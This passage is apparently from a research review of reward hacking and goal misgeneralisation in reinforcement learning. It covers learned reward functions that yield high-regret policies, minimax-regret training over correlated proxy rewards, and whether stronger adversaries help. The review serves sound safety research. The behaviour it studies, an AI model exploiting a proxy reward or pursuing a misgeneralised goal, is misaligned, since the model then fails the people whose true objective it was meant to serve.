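The difficulty remains when the reward function is learned from data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can have low error on its own data and still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the distribution shift that commonly occurs during policy optimisation. An adversary that searches for unusual levels would probably increase this shift.

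### Later work and more capable adversaries

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes applying minimax regret to uncertainty about the reward. The objective minimises the largest regret over the possible values of r, a number that describes how closely a proxy reward correlates with the true one. The paper suggests adapting Prioritized Level Replay or the method of Monette and colleagues to choose values of r during training. It leaves this to future work and describes estimating how often a policy visits each situation as the likely main difficulty.

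No independent replications of the goal misgeneralisation experiments seem to have appeared by October 2026, so the evidence that regret training helps comes mainly from one team and three small, deterministic grid worlds. The open-source library *jaxgmg* provides environments and baseline algorithms for studying goal misgeneralisation. It could make further tests easier, although it is unfinished research code, according to its documentation.

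Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. ACCEL's advantage over robust PLR with the oracle score supports this on a small scale, but with the sampled score in Keys and Chests, the more flexible adversary did worse. A more capable adversary would also be better at finding levels where the regret estimate or the reward function is wrong, so stronger search is useful only if both improve too.
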